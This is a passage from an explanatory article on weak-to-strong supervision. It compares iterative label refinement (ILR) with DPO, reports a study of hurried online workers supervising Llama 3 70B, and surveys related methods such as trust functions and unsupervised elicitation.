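ILR also beat DPO in the other three settings. The version of DPO in the third row compares new responses with the original demonstrations, much as ILR does, but its performance still declines. This suggests that ILR's advantage comes mainly from correcting the data and retraining, not from asking the supervisor about different pairs.

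Even poor comparisons can improve a dataset. Suppose demonstrations and new responses are each correct 30% of the time, independently. In 21% of pairs only the new response is correct, and in another 21% only the demonstration is. If the supervisor picks the correct one in 60% of these pairs, with no limit on replacements, the share of correct demonstrations rises by 0.21 × 0.6 − 0.21 × 0.4, or 4.2 percentage points. But if the supervisor usually picks the wrong one on some type of problem, ILR will make those demonstrations worse. The comparisons are still necessary, because replacing demonstrations without them lowered performance on every task.

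### Supervisors in a hurry

Ye and colleagues repeated the experiment with online workers supervising Llama 3 70B. The workers wrote 1,000 demonstrations for everyday instructions. They had one to two minutes for each demonstration and up to a minute for each comparison. One worker, asked to explain a random forest, described a natural forest missing from maps. During ILR, a worker replaced that answer with the model's explanation of the machine learning method.

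Over two rounds, ILR improved the student quickly and steadily. DPO with a weak penalty improved it quickly and then levelled off, while DPO with a strong penalty improved it slowly. For more than 20% of the prompts in each round of ILR, workers were at least moderately confident that the model's response was better, though they chose fewer new responses in the second round. This may be because the student had fewer improvements left to offer, or because its answers had become harder to judge.

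These results most resembled the simulations with unreliable demonstrations but reliable comparisons. The workers apparently wrote poorly under time pressure but judged answers fairly well, so the study provides little evidence about people who can't tell which answer is better. People who lack time also make different mistakes from people who lack the necessary knowledge. Ye and colleagues tested only DPO, so reinforcement learning with a separate reward model might do better.

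### Long and open-ended outputs

The most striking recent result still concerns choices between two options. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude agents search for better ways to train a four-billion-parameter student with a half-billion-parameter teacher. On predicting which of two chat responses people prefer, the agents' best method recovered 97% of the performance gap, compared with 23% for two of the researchers who had spent seven days tuning existing methods. The best method also worked for judging whether mathematics and code were correct. But when the researchers applied another of the agents' leading methods to Claude Sonnet 4 with production training systems, performance improved by only half a point, which could have been noise.

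Other recent methods try to discard bad labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses the teacher's internal representations to predict which of its labels are correct. Training only on the trusted labels matched or beat training on true labels for general knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games. *DC-W2S* (2026) selects reliable labels to train reward models that score steps of biological reasoning. Both methods are easiest to apply when a label is either correct or incorrect. *Breaking the Long Horizon* (2026) notes that each passage in a long text can have many valid versions and usually has no single true label. It therefore rewards the quality of passages instead of their correctness, which still requires a judge who can recognise quality.

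Another option is to use no outside labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) searches for a set of labels in which the model can infer each label from the others. An assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet and trained this way performed about as well as one trained with human supervision. This is encouraging for open-ended tasks, but a consistent bias, such as always preferring longer answers, would also make labels easy to predict from one another.

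ILR has been tested only on fairly short responses, of at most 512 tokens in the simulations. It replaces whole demonstrations, which makes sense for a wrong answer to a mathematics problem. But a 20-page research plan might have a better budget than the model's version and a worse experiment, and replacing the plan would lose the better budget. Ye and colleagues suggest combining the good parts of both, but parts of different plans may not fit together. When both plans are good, repeated replacement could also make the dataset less varied, and the paper's accuracy scores and win rates don't measure variety.
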